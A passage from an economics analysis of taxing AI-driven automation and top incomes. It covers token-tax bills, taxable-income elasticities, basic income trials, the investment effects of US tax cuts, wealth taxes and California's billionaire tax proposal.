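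Their measure of the loss is also incomplete because it counts the fall in wages and profits but not buyers' gain from lower prices. In the basic model, each firm makes the same amount whether or not it automates and sells everything it makes, so weaker demand lowers prices without leaving goods unsold. Buyers get the same goods for less money.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect such a trap to show up as falling profits during mass layoffs, but they say displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to test this. Their model is more convincing as a warning about a sudden wave of layoffs than as a case for a permanent tax, because in a sudden wave workers' spending might fall faster than other spending replaced it.

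### Token taxes and the 2026 proposals

Politicians have mostly been looking for money to help displaced workers. Ramzanali's October 2026 list of 34 options ranges from water fees for data centers to a wealth tax. Four fall on employers who automate: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labor and capital, a tax on layoffs and a surcharge for displaced workers. Equal treatment comes closest to what Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. A layoff tax is closer to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's recommendation because it taxes the lost job itself, but it may make firms slower to hire.

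Senator Brian Schatz planned an excise tax on AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, living stipends and health benefits, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes other plans, including a tax on data centers' energy use. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that the debate has moved to which tax to choose before lawmakers have decided what it should achieve.

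The most developed plan is a token tax, a tax on the units of text or data that an AI model processes. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced one in August in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the tax would start at 2 percent of the value of a company's tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever raises more. The money would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview that TaxProf Blog reposted, that taxing the higher amount would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

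At these rates, the bill is mostly a revenue tax. The token calculation gives the higher amount only when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times what it earns from them, as might happen with a free chatbot.

The starting rates would not pay for many jobs. For every $100 billion of AI sales, a 3 percent tax raises $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people in one percentage point of US unemployment.

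The rates rise with unemployment. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, the unemployment measure also counts people who have given up looking for work. The formula does not depend on why people lost their jobs, so the tax on AI would go up in an ordinary recession even if nobody had lost a job to AI. It would also go up if AI caused mass unemployment, when the jobs program would need the money most.

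Casar argues in The American Prospect that the tax would slow job losses and fund new jobs. At the starting rates, it would hardly slow job losses. If AI does a $100 job for $30, a 3 percent tax adds 90 cents to the cost, whereas the tax required in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is $30.

At higher rates, it would matter much more who pays. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, follows Korinek and Lockwood in exempting business use. Its example is a 10 percent charge added to the bill for tokens. Each government would tax use in its own country, wherever the company runs the model, so countries without large data centers would also receive revenue. In an example from a press article that TaxProf Blog reposted, someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter would pay the tax, but someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign would not.

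Exempting businesses from a token tax preserves production efficiency, but it also exempts nearly all the automation that worries people. If a bank replaces its clerks with AI, a token tax on final users collects nothing. A broad consumption tax would still collect from the bank's customers when they spent money, and the government would not have to define a token. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, who thinks existing kinds of tax on income and consumption can handle AI.

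A token tax on business use would apply to the bank, but also to a hospital whose nurses use AI to keep better records, because a token count does not show whether the AI replaced someone or helped them. Acemoglu and colleagues designed their automation tax to avoid taxing machines that help people do their jobs, since those machines tend to raise employment.

Rep. Greg Casar's bill would tax companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, only if they use them to reduce workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A tax inspector would then have to show why a company employs fewer people than before. A firm that stopped replacing staff who left could say that AI was not the reason.

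## How much work changes when taxes and transfers change

A long-standing worry about taxes and transfers is that they lead people to work less. The more strongly people respond, the more output is lost to redistribution, and the more automation could reduce that loss by making output depend less on their work.

### What tax returns show

Most evidence on taxes comes from tax returns, which record income but not hours. Economists use them to estimate the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income changes when the share of their next dollar that people keep changes by 1 percent.

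Early estimates were much higher. Feldstein compared tax returns from before and after a 1986 reform that cut the top US rate from 50 to 28 percent, and his estimates of the elasticity of taxable income ranged from 1 to 3. At such values, a government could easily lose money by raising taxes on high earners. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2012), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, point out that Feldstein's top group contained only 57 returns. The reform also changed what counted as taxable income, and many business owners began to report their profits on personal returns, so their reported incomes jumped even if they were doing the same work.

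Saez and colleagues put the best later estimates of the elasticity between 0.12 and 0.40. They calculate that with an elasticity of 0.25, a tax increase on the richest 1 percent costs that group about $1.34 for each dollar it raises. About a quarter of what the rich give up is therefore lost, which is the leak in Okun's bucket. With an elasticity of 0.5, the leak is about 40 percent, still less than the 60 percent Okun would accept.

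Even this probably overstates the loss, because it counts all the income that disappears from tax returns as lost to the economy. One study that Saez and colleagues review found an elasticity of 0.40 for taxable income but only 0.12 for income before deductions, and nearly all of the response came from people who itemized their deductions. Another found that top earners' reported incomes surged in the 1980s while their hours did not change. Executives cashed in stock options in 1992, before a higher top rate took effect. Saez and colleagues found strong evidence that top earners change when and how they report income, but no compelling evidence that they change how much they work.

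Suppose a consultant moves $100,000 of fees from her personal return, where she would pay 40 percent, to a company that pays 21 percent. Her personal taxable income falls by $100,000, just as if she had turned down the work. But her clients still get their advice, and the government still collects $21,000. The government can also prevent this loss of revenue, by closing the gap between the two rates, more easily than it can stop people from working less.

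Giaccobasso, Bergolo and colleagues (2025), in *How do Top Earners Respond to Taxation*, found a good deal of income shifting after Uruguay raised its top tax rates on labor income. Some top earners moved their income to corporate or capital income, which the country taxed at lower, flat rates. The reform still raised money, with an efficiency cost of 27 percent of the projected revenue increase, but it did little to reduce inequality.

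The estimates also depend on researchers' choices. Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, collected 1,720 estimates from 61 studies. The estimates averaged 0.29 for income before deductions and 0.40 for income after them. Typical estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 before deductions and from 0.07 to 0.83 after them, depending on how researchers separated the effect of a tax change from other causes of changes in income. Neisser also found signs that researchers tend to publish results that are statistically significant or close to what others have found, so there is reason for some caution about the averages.

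The true response could be larger. Most studies cover only a few years, and someone who works harder because she keeps more of her pay may not earn more until she changes jobs. Kleven, Kreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Micro versus Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, followed Danish workers who switched jobs and estimated a long-run elasticity of about 0.5, compared with 0.2 in the short run. If this holds elsewhere, many studies have measured less than half of the true response.

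Mertens and Montiel Olea's *Marginal Tax Rates and Income* instead used the timing of American tax reforms between 1946 and 2012, and estimated an elasticity of around 1.2. This is a short-run figure for reported income, so it may include income that people moved into low-tax years. Neisser left studies of this type out of her comparison because they measure something different. The estimate is too far from the others to be a good central guess, but it is a reason not to treat 0.25 as settled.

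High earners seem to respond more to tax changes than other people do. *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation* (Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a Norwegian reform that cut marginal rates. Leaving out the income effect, it estimates an elasticity of 0.1 for people on middle incomes and around 0.45 for people on high incomes. These figures fall to 0 and 0.3 when the income effect is included, because a tax cut makes people richer and so gives them a reason to work less. *Is the elasticity of taxable income mostly an income effect*, a study of regional tax reforms, also finds that high earners respond more. It attributes this to high earners reacting more to the change in their total tax bill, or to how noticeable the reform is, than to the marginal rate. Deadweight loss comes from the substitution effect, so if this is right, taxing high earners causes less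 of it than their elasticity suggests, although the government still loses revenue when their taxable income falls.

### The top rate that raises the most money

Economists use the elasticity to calculate the top tax rate that would raise the most revenue:

top rate = 1 / (1 + 1.5 × elasticity)

The 1.5 describes the distribution of top incomes in the United States. People with incomes above a high threshold earn roughly three times the threshold on average. If the top rate starts at $500,000, for example, the people who pay it earn about $1.5 million on average and pay it on $1 million of that, so their total income is 1.5 times the part taxed at the top rate.

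Suppose a top earner makes $1.5 million, of which $1 million is taxed at the top rate of 50 percent. If the government raises that rate by one point and she doesn't react, it collects another $10,000 from her. But she now keeps 49 cents of her next dollar instead of 50, which is 2 percent less. With an elasticity of 0.25, her income falls by 0.5 percent, or $7,500. The government loses half of that in tax, so it gains $6,250 instead of $10,000. At a top rate of 73 percent, a one-point increase loses as much as it collects, so raising the rate further brings in no more revenue.

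| Elasticity of taxable income | Top rate that raises the most revenue |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.2 | 36% |

These rates include every tax on the next dollar earned, including income tax, Medicare tax, state taxes and sales taxes. For top American earners, the combined rate on that dollar is now roughly 45 percent. That rate would raise the most money if the elasticity were about 0.8, which is well above most estimates, so the United States can probably collect more from its highest earners by taxing them more. Whether it should adopt the revenue-maximizing rate is a separate question, because that rate gives no weight to the well-being of the people who pay it. The formula also leaves out any loss to other people when inventors work less.

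Graber and colleagues conclude that cutting top tax rates in Norway would raise revenue. Their result does not necessarily apply to the United States, where top earnings are more spread out. When top earnings are less spread out, less of top earners' income lies above the threshold, and the 1.5 in the formula is replaced by a larger number. If that number were 2.5, an elasticity of 0.45 would give a top rate of 47 percent. Norwegian top earners already face a higher rate than that if employers' payroll taxes are counted.

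Economists disagree about how high the American top tax rate should go. In a 2019 University of Chicago survey, 20 economists disagreed and eight agreed that a 70 percent federal top rate would raise substantially more revenue without lowering economic activity, according to a Cato Institute review. The question combined two claims, so an economist who expected more revenue but slightly less activity would have had to disagree. State and payroll taxes would also push the total rate above 73 percent, the revenue-maximizing rate for an elasticity of 0.25.

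### Pay won by bargaining

The formula assumes that when top earners report less income, the economy loses that income. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva challenged this assumption in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (2014), arguing that some top pay comes from bargaining at the expense of shareholders or other employees.

Suppose a chief executive could get another $1 million a year by lobbying the board. She would keep $600,000 of it with a 40 percent tax but only $200,000 with an 80 percent tax, so she might not bother at the higher rate. If she didn't, her taxable income would be $1 million lower, but the company would produce as much as before, and other people would benefit from the money it kept.

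In the main example in "Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes", the total elasticity of top incomes is 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from bargaining over pay. The best top tax rate is then 83 percent, compared with 57 percent if none of the elasticity came from bargaining. The elasticity that economists measure from tax returns is therefore not enough to choose a tax rate, because the same fall in reported income could mean lost output or a smaller transfer from shareholders to executives.

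Their evidence for bargaining is suggestive. The rich countries that cut their top tax rates most since the 1960s had the largest increases in the top 1 percent's share of income, but they did not grow noticeably faster. Chief executives also tend to earn more where top rates are low, even after allowing for the size and performance of their firms. But much else changed in these countries over those decades, and this comparison could easily miss a modest effect on growth. The 0.3 is also illustrative rather than measured. Bargaining probably explains more of the pay of executives than of surgeons or athletes, but a single top rate applies to all of them.

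### What people do when they receive money

CBS News reports that Sam Altman proposed the best-known recent American trial of cash payments in 2016, partly because he thought technology might eliminate "traditional jobs" and make a universal basic income necessary. Two nonprofits ran the payments in Texas and Illinois. Between November 2020 and October 2023, 1,000 people chosen at random received $1,000 a month, and another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. Participants were 21 to 40 when they joined, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent.

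In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), the people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. They were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned about $1,800 a year less, not counting the payments. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the study could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. They became more interested in starting businesses but were not clearly more likely to start one. Younger recipients may have studied more, though the evidence is weak.

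The German trial was similar but much smaller. A donor-funded organization paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and researchers compared them with 1,580 others. All of them lived alone, and none were unemployed at the start. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reported in April 2025 that recipients did not withdraw from the labor market and had better mental health. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no change in employment, but recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and about 3 percent switched to part-time work.

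The German and American trials had compatible results, although headlines made them look like opposites. Hours fell by almost the same amount in both. The German trial was too small to detect a change in employment of less than about 5 percentage points in either direction, so it could not have ruled out the American fall of 3.9 points.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund that invests oil revenue. It was $1,606 in 2019. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of other states that had similar employment before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people employed, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

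Economists also use lottery winners to study unearned income. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote surveyed Massachusetts winners, many of whom received their prizes in yearly installments for 20 years. David Cesarini and colleagues followed Swedish winners in government records, and Mikhail Golosov and colleagues followed American winners in federal tax data. The table compares the results.

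| Who received money | Amount and duration | Effect on earnings or work |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income Americans in the trial | $1,000 a month for 3 years | Households earned 29 cents less per dollar received |
| Single Germans in the trial | €1,200 a month for 3 years | 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Everyone in Alaska | About $1,600 a year, indefinitely | No change in employment, more part-time work |
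| Massachusetts lottery winners | Yearly payments for 20 years | Earned 11 cents less per dollar received |
| Swedish lottery winners | Mostly lump sums | Earned 4 to 17 cents less per dollar over a lifetime |
| American lottery winners in tax data | Mostly lump sums | Households earned about 50 cents less per dollar |

Some transfers increase work. Paycheck Plus, a program in New York and Atlanta, paid a bonus to low-income people only if they had jobs, so the substitution effect encouraged them to take a job. Vivalt and colleagues cite a combined analysis that found the program raised employment by a little under 2 percentage points in its second and third years.

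### Why the results differ

The size of the payment explains part of the difference. If Alaskans responded as strongly as the individual recipients in the American trial, who earned 16 cents less per dollar received, a $1,606 dividend would reduce a person's earnings by about $260 a year, a drop that would be hard to detect in statewide employment figures. Alaska's result is therefore good evidence that a small basic income does little harm to employment, but much weaker evidence about one large enough to live on.

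The dividend also differs because everyone gets it at once. Alaskans spend some of the money locally, so shops and restaurants hire more people, which can offset the drop in work among people who choose to work less. A trial that pays a few hundred people scattered over a large area cannot produce this effect.

Comparisons between lotteries and monthly payments depend on how much of the money people save. Researchers usually cannot see what lottery winners spend, so they assume that winners spread their prize over the rest of their lives. On that assumption, a 30-year-old in the American trial should have used only about $95 of the extra $950 a month while the payments lasted and saved the rest, but participants saved almost none of the extra money. WU Vienna, which took part in the German study, reports that recipients there saved more than a third of their payments, more than twice what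 the comparison group saved. That may help explain why the German recipients changed their work so little.

The lottery studies' results are also closer before researchers convert prizes into yearly income. For each $100 won, American winners earned a little over $2 less per year and Swedish winners about $1 less. This twofold difference is much smaller than the gap in the table.

People with higher incomes also seem to reduce their work more when they receive money. Golosov and colleagues found this among lottery winners, and Vivalt and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American trial, though they describe their subgroup comparison as exploratory. If so, the income effect of a transfer increases work among the people who pay for it more than it reduces work among those who receive it, and redistribution may discourage work less than the trials suggest.

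### What a permanent basic income would add

Donors, lottery players or an oil fund paid for these payments, so the studies show the income effect of receiving them but not the effect of the taxes that would fund them.

A basic income of $12,000 a year for each of about 265 million American adults would cost around $3.2 trillion, more than a tenth of national output. If a tax on earnings funded all of it, and earnings were two-thirds of output, tax rates would have to rise by about 16 percentage points even if nobody changed their behavior. Someone who earned $75,000 would pay another $12,000 in tax and get $12,000 back, so she would be no richer. But if her marginal rate had been 30 percent, it would now be 46 percent, and she would keep 23 percent less of each extra dollar. With an elasticity of 0.25, her earnings would fall by about 6 percent. Replacing some existing benefits with the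 basic income would reduce the cost, and so the tax.

The payments themselves seem to cause a fairly small loss in comparison. If recipients value their extra free time as much as the take-home pay they give up, the rest of the public loses only the tax recipients would have paid. Bernhard and colleagues estimate this loss at about €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5 percent of the payment, although their margin of error includes zero. In the American trial, earnings fell by 29 cents per dollar paid, so at a 30 percent tax rate the public would lose about 9 cents per dollar.

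Three years is also too short for most people to give up a career or decide not to train for one. A permanent payment would make people richer for life, so they might reduce their work by more. But recipients in the American trial spent the money as it came in instead of saving for the years after it ended, so they may already have behaved much as they would with a permanent income. The effect on their earnings grew during most of the trial and shrank toward the end, and nobody can tell from that what it would have been in year ten.

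Bastani and Waldenström expect a universal basic income to do large, lasting damage by giving many people less reason to work and study. The trials do not support their claim about studying. About 3 percent more of the German recipients enrolled in training or education, and the American trial found no significant change overall. Bastani and Waldenström's concern about work is harder to dismiss because they describe a permanent, tax-funded program. They also think a basic income might be the only sensible policy in the very long run, once the economy needs much less human labor.

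None of the studies can show how people would respond in a highly automated economy. The recipients lived where wages still mattered and most of their neighbors worked. If wages fell by half, a $12,000 payment would be larger relative to pay, and many people might stop working. Others might work more because they needed the money. No trial has tested either possibility, because none has changed the wages people could earn.

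### When a machine can do the same work

Automation also changes how much output the economy loses when someone stops working. Suppose a translator earns $200 a day and no machine can do her job. If a tax or transfer leads her to stop, the economy loses $200 of translation a day. Now suppose software can do the same work for $20 a day. Few customers would pay her much more than that, so her pay falls to about $20. If she stops, customers still get the translation, and the economy loses only the $20 of chips and electricity that the software uses each day.

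Software can replace a worker at little loss to the economy only if it is cheap as well as capable. If it cost $190, her customers would barely notice that she had left, but replacing her would use up $190 worth of resources.

A lower wage also reduces the tax she pays. At a 40 percent rate, the government collects $80 a day from her before automation and $8 afterward. If a basic income leads her to quit, the government loses $8 a day instead of $80. As machines improve, transfers cost less in lost tax, but Korinek and Lockwood found that wages also supply less of the money to pay for them.

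Some workers will become more valuable instead. If AI makes people richer and they spend more on nursing that no machine can provide, a nurse's pay might rise from $300 to $600 a day, and each hour she stopped working would then reduce the economy's output by twice as much as before. Growiec and colleagues expect human work to remain necessary as long as AI can automate only some essential tasks. Once it can do all of them, they think people's work will become replaceable and wages will gradually stop being people's main source of income. During the transition, a steeply progressive income tax would fall most heavily on the workers whom machines could not replace, and their lost hours would reduce output the most.

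## How much investment and invention respond to taxes

As machines do more of the production, losing hours of work lowers output less and losing machines lowers it more. An economy with a tenth fewer machines produces about 4 percent less if capital earns 40 percent of income, and about 8 percent less if capital earns 80 percent. A tax would then reduce output mainly by leading people to build and invent less, or to do so elsewhere. Economists know less about these responses than about how hours of work respond, because investments take years to pay off and companies invest more in good times whatever the tax rate.

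### Two American tax cuts

In 2003, Congress cut the top federal tax rate on dividends from 38.6 to 15 percent. President Bush said this would give companies capital to build factories and hire people. Investment rose by 31 percent over the next five years, but it had risen by 34 percent in the five years after the recession of the early 1990s, without a dividend tax cut.

Yagan (2015), in *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy*, separated the effect of the 2003 dividend tax cut from that of the economic recovery by comparing C-corporations, whose shareholders pay tax on dividends, with S-corporations, whose shareholders do not. Both types work in the same industries at similar sizes, and their investment had moved together before 2003. Yagan used tax returns from about 73,000 mostly mid-sized private companies and found that it kept moving together afterwards. He estimated the elasticity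 of investment at zero and could rule out anything above 0.08, whereas the usual theory had predicted between 0.21 and 0.41. Employees' pay did not rise either. C-corporations did respond to the tax cut by immediately paying out 21 percent more to their shareholders than S-corporations did.

The most likely explanation is that most companies invest money they have already earned. Suppose a company has $100 of profit and can earn 10 percent by investing it for a year. At the old tax rate, its shareholders could receive $61.40 now or $67.54 in a year. At the new rate, they could receive $85 now or $93.50 in a year. They gain 10 percent by waiting at either rate, so the tax cut gives the company no new reason to invest.

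A dividend tax does reduce the return on money that investors put into new shares. An investor who put in $100 and received $10 a year in dividends kept $6.14 under the old rate and $8.50 under the new one. Taxes on shareholders should therefore matter more to young AI companies, which have to raise money from outside, than to established ones that can invest their profits. Even for young companies the effect may be modest. Steven Rosenthal and Livia Mucciolo estimate that only about a quarter of American corporate shares belong to people who pay US tax on dividends and capital gains. Pension funds, universities and foreigners own most of the rest.

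Yagan considers other explanations. Companies may not have relied on the tax cut, which was due to expire after a few years, or investment may respond little to tax. The evidence from 2017 counts against the second explanation.

The 2017 law cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, up from half. *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that a company with an average tax cut invested 20 percent more in the United States than it would have with no change. The gain shrinks when every company tries to expand, because competition for workers raises wages and some projects are no longer worthwhile. The paper projects that domestic corporate capital will end up about 7 percent larger in the long run. The law cost the government 41 percent of its corporate tax revenue,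 and faster growth recovered only 2 percentage points of that.

The same research implies that wages will eventually be about $750 a year higher per worker, compared with the $4,000 to $9,000 the White House had predicted. Across all workers, that adds up to a little over half a percent of national output, which is close to the revenue the government gave up. Albrecht and Michel's claim that workers end up bearing taxes on capital therefore holds up fairly well, at least while new machines still raise wages. But Patrick Kennedy and colleagues, who also compared C- and S-corporations, found that most of the wage gains went to the best-paid employees.

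Chodorow-Reich and colleagues also estimated what each part of the law would have done alone. The lower rate would have raised corporate capital by 3.4 percent after ten years and reduced corporate tax revenue by about a third. The immediate deduction would have raised capital by 1.7 percent and reduced revenue by about an eighth, so it produced roughly a third more capital per dollar of lost revenue.

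A rate cut costs the government more than an immediate deduction because it also rewards past investment. Suppose a company owns factories that earn $1 million a year and is considering a new machine. Cutting the rate from 35 to 21 percent saves it $140,000 a year on the old factories, whether or not it buys the machine. An immediate deduction saves it money only if it buys the machine. For the same reason, a government that keeps the deduction can raise the rate without discouraging much new investment, as long as the profits stay in the country.

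### Less saving or less reporting

Taxes on wealth can lead people to save less or to report less wealth than they own. Only lower saving could leave the economy with fewer machines.

Until the late 1980s, Denmark taxed household wealth at 2.2 percent a year above a threshold that about one household in fifty exceeded. The tax took half the return on savings that earned 4.4 percent. From 1989, the government cut the rate to 1 percent and doubled the threshold for couples. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2019) compares couples who no longer owed the tax with equally rich single people who still did. After eight years, the couples had 19 percent more taxable wealth than they would have had otherwise.

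The estimate for the very richest families relies on a rule that capped each household's total tax bill. Families already at the cap paid nothing extra on an additional krone of wealth, so the lower rate did not change their incentives. Those below the cap had 31 percent more taxable wealth after eight years. Between a tenth and a fifth of these increases would have happened without any change in behavior, because families who pay less tax have more left to invest.

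Jakobsen and colleagues use a model of lifetime saving to project that the effects would grow to 30 and 65 percent after 30 years. This implies a long-run elasticity of taxable wealth with respect to the after-tax return of 0.77 for moderately rich families and 1.15 for the richest, which is large compared with most estimates for earnings. A flat tax on the return would raise the most revenue at a rate of 1 / (1 + elasticity), or about 56 percent for the moderately rich and 47 percent for the richest. The old wealth tax alone took about that share of the return, and families also owed income tax on it, so Denmark was probably taxing its richest savers above the revenue-maximizing rate.

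The elasticities are still far from the infinite one that Chamley and Judd in effect assumed. They are also well below 2.8, the level at which, by Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, the American tax system would stop favoring machines over workers. The estimates may be too low, because the study followed people who were already rich and could not show whether the tax had stopped others from starting companies.

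Danish banks and stockbrokers reported most assets directly to the tax office, so families had little room to hide them. If many families had been adjusting their returns to escape the tax, many would have reported wealth just under the threshold, but few did. Jakobsen and colleagues still cannot fully separate saving from avoidance, because families valued unlisted shares and some other assets themselves.

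Swiss cantons set their own wealth taxes, and people declare their own financial wealth, which banks do not report. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) found that cutting the rate by one percentage point raised declared wealth by at least 43 percent after six years. In Lucerne, which halved its tax in 2009 while neighboring Bern made a much smaller cut, higher saving explained at most 6 percent of the increase in declared wealth. People moving in explained 24 percent, and rising house prices 21 percent. The remaining 49 percent came from people who had not moved but declared more financial assets, most plausibly because they had been hiding some before.

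Brülhart and colleagues compared their result with studies of other countries.

| Country | Who paid the tax | Method | Rise in declared wealth for a one-point tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Richest 4% | Clustering at a threshold | 0.3% |
| Colombia | Richest 1% | Clustering at a threshold | 0.6% to 2% |
| Netherlands | People with more than €17,000 | Tax reform | 14% after 4 years |
| Denmark | Richest 1% | Tax reform | 25% after 8 years |
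| Catalonia | Richest 1% | Tax reform | 32% after 4 years |
| Switzerland | Richest third | Tax reform | 43% after 5 years |

The estimates for Sweden and Colombia are low mainly because of the method. Researchers counted how many people reported wealth just below a point where the tax rose, which picks up quick adjustments to a tax return but misses changes in saving that build up over years. The Swiss estimate is probably larger because people could easily hide money or move to a nearby canton with lower taxes. Neither response would reduce output much, and a government could stop much of the hiding by making banks report their customers' wealth.

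Lower saving by Danish families need not mean fewer machines in Denmark either, because foreign investors can pay for them. For a small country, a wealth tax on residents mostly changes who owns the capital. If every country adopted one, as Trammell and Patel would like, there would be no untaxed foreign investors to replace the lost savings, and output would fall by more.

### California's billionaire tax

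California came close to a much bigger test with Proposition 40, which would have taken a one-time 5 percent of the net worth of residents with more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. In November 2026, 52 percent of voters rejected it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. The ban covers business holdings and intellectual property too, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Only another ballot measure can undo it, so even a redesigned wealth tax on the owners of California's AI companies would need voters' approval.

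The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, so people had to leave ten months before the vote to avoid it. Fortune counted six of the state's 214 billionaires who had reportedly left in time. Those six would have owed $27 billion, about a quarter of the $100 billion that supporters expected, so a few departures can greatly reduce the revenue from a tax on so few people.

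Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, estimate that publicly known departures had already removed 28.6 percent of the wealth the tax would have reached. After also allowing for the risk that courts would strike the tax down, they expected it to raise about $30 billion. They expected California to lose more than that in income tax from the people who left, making the state $38.9 billion worse off in present value.

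In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman expected the tax to raise about $100 billion with only minor losses of income tax. Saez advised on the measure's design without pay, and Jaros and Rauh are affiliated with the Hoover Institution. According to Lin (2026), *Billionaires fleeing California could turn a $30 billion tax windfall*, economists who helped to design the tax think that some people who announced a move, including Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, probably still counted as residents on January 1. Announcing a move does not end tax residence, so 28.6 percent may be too high. Other billionaires stayed, and Mark Zuckerberg said he would remain for eight years, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

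The two groups roughly agree on how much income tax California's billionaires pay. Jaros and Rauh put it at $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion a year, and Boll and colleagues at $4.3 billion in 2025. They disagree mainly about how many billionaires would leave and for how long. If departures cost the state $2 billion a year, near the middle of Jaros and Rauh's range for those losses, it would take 15 years to use up $30 billion of revenue from the tax, and longer if the state had invested the money. The state would eventually lose money if the departures were permanent, but it would come out ahead if many people returned after a few years or new billionaires replaced them. Boll and colleagues object that it is inconsistent to assume that the tax happens once but that people leave forever. That is reasonable, but people might also stay away because they did not believe the tax would happen only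 once. The union behind Proposition 40 has already talked about trying again in 2028.

Because the tax failed, nobody will find out how much it would have raised. The departures show that a few very rich people will move to another American state to avoid a large tax bill. They are weak evidence about the effects of a federal tax, which American citizens owe wherever they live. They are also weak evidence about lost output. When a founder moves to Florida, California loses tax revenue, but the company's engineers and data centers stay where they were.

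### Inventors who move and inventors who stop

The best long-run evidence on taxes and invention comes from *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, by Ufuk Akcigit, John Grigsby, Tom Nicholas and Stefanie Stantcheva. The paper follows the people behind American patents since 1920 from state to state and matches them to the personal and corporate taxes each state charged.

High-tax states differ from low-tax ones in many other ways, so "Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century" uses three approaches to separate out the effect of taxes. It compares inventors in the same state and year who faced different rates because they earned different amounts. It compares neighboring counties on either side of a state border. It also isolates the changes in people's tax bills that came from federal rather than state law. Under all three approaches, higher taxes went with fewer patents.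 In the 2018 version of the paper, a one-point rise in a state's top personal tax rate was associated with about 4 percent fewer patents, and a one-point rise in the corporate rate with about 6 percent fewer. The average quality of patents, judged by how often later patents cited them, changed little.

These effects are very large. If inventors keep 60 cents of each additional dollar they earn, a one-point tax increase reduces the amount they keep by about 1.7 percent, so a 4 percent fall in patents implies an elasticity of about 2.4. Jones assumed an elasticity of 0.2 for the effort of inventors and entrepreneurs.

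Part of the difference comes from inventors moving. When an inventor leaves New York for Texas, her patents move with her and the national total doesn't change. Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors from elsewhere were far more sensitive to a state's taxes, with an elasticity of about 1.2, than inventors who came from that state, whose elasticity was about 0.1. They concluded that moves between states explain an important part of the effect on patents, but not all of it.

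That leaves a wide range of possible responses to a national tax. If moves explained three-quarters of the response, the remaining elasticity would be 0.6, three times what Jones assumed, and his argument against high top rates would be stronger. If they explained nine-tenths, it would be close to his figure. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, because many are worth little and the improvements in shops and offices that Jones had in mind are often never patented.

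Taxes on companies will matter more than taxes on inventors if machines take over much of the research. After the 2017 tax law, companies with an average tax change raised their research spending relative to companies whose taxes did not change. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues put the short-run increase at about 14 percent for multinationals and 4 percent for companies that operated only in the United States. Some of the increase may have been research spending moved forward, because the law made deductions for research less generous from 2022.

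### Growth across countries

David Hope and Julian Limberg found in *The Economic Consequences of Major Tax Cuts for the Rich* (2022) that large tax cuts for the rich had no detectable effect on growth or unemployment over the following five years. If taxes on the rich greatly reduced investment and invention, growth should have risen after the cuts. The paper uses five decades of data from 18 rich countries and combines taxes on income, capital and assets into one measure. It compares each country that made one of the largest cuts with similar countries that had not cut taxes at the time. The richest 1 percent's share of income rose by a little under one percentage point over the same five years.

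This is good evidence that such tax cuts do not pay for themselves within a few years, and it fits the finding of Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva that countries with larger cuts in top rates did not grow noticeably faster. It is much weaker evidence about slow effects. In Jones's example, raising the top rate from 50 to 75 percent eventually reduces output by about 7 percent. If that loss took 30 years, annual growth would be lower by less than a quarter of a percentage point. National growth rates often change by two points from year to year, so a five-year comparison could easily miss an effect that small.

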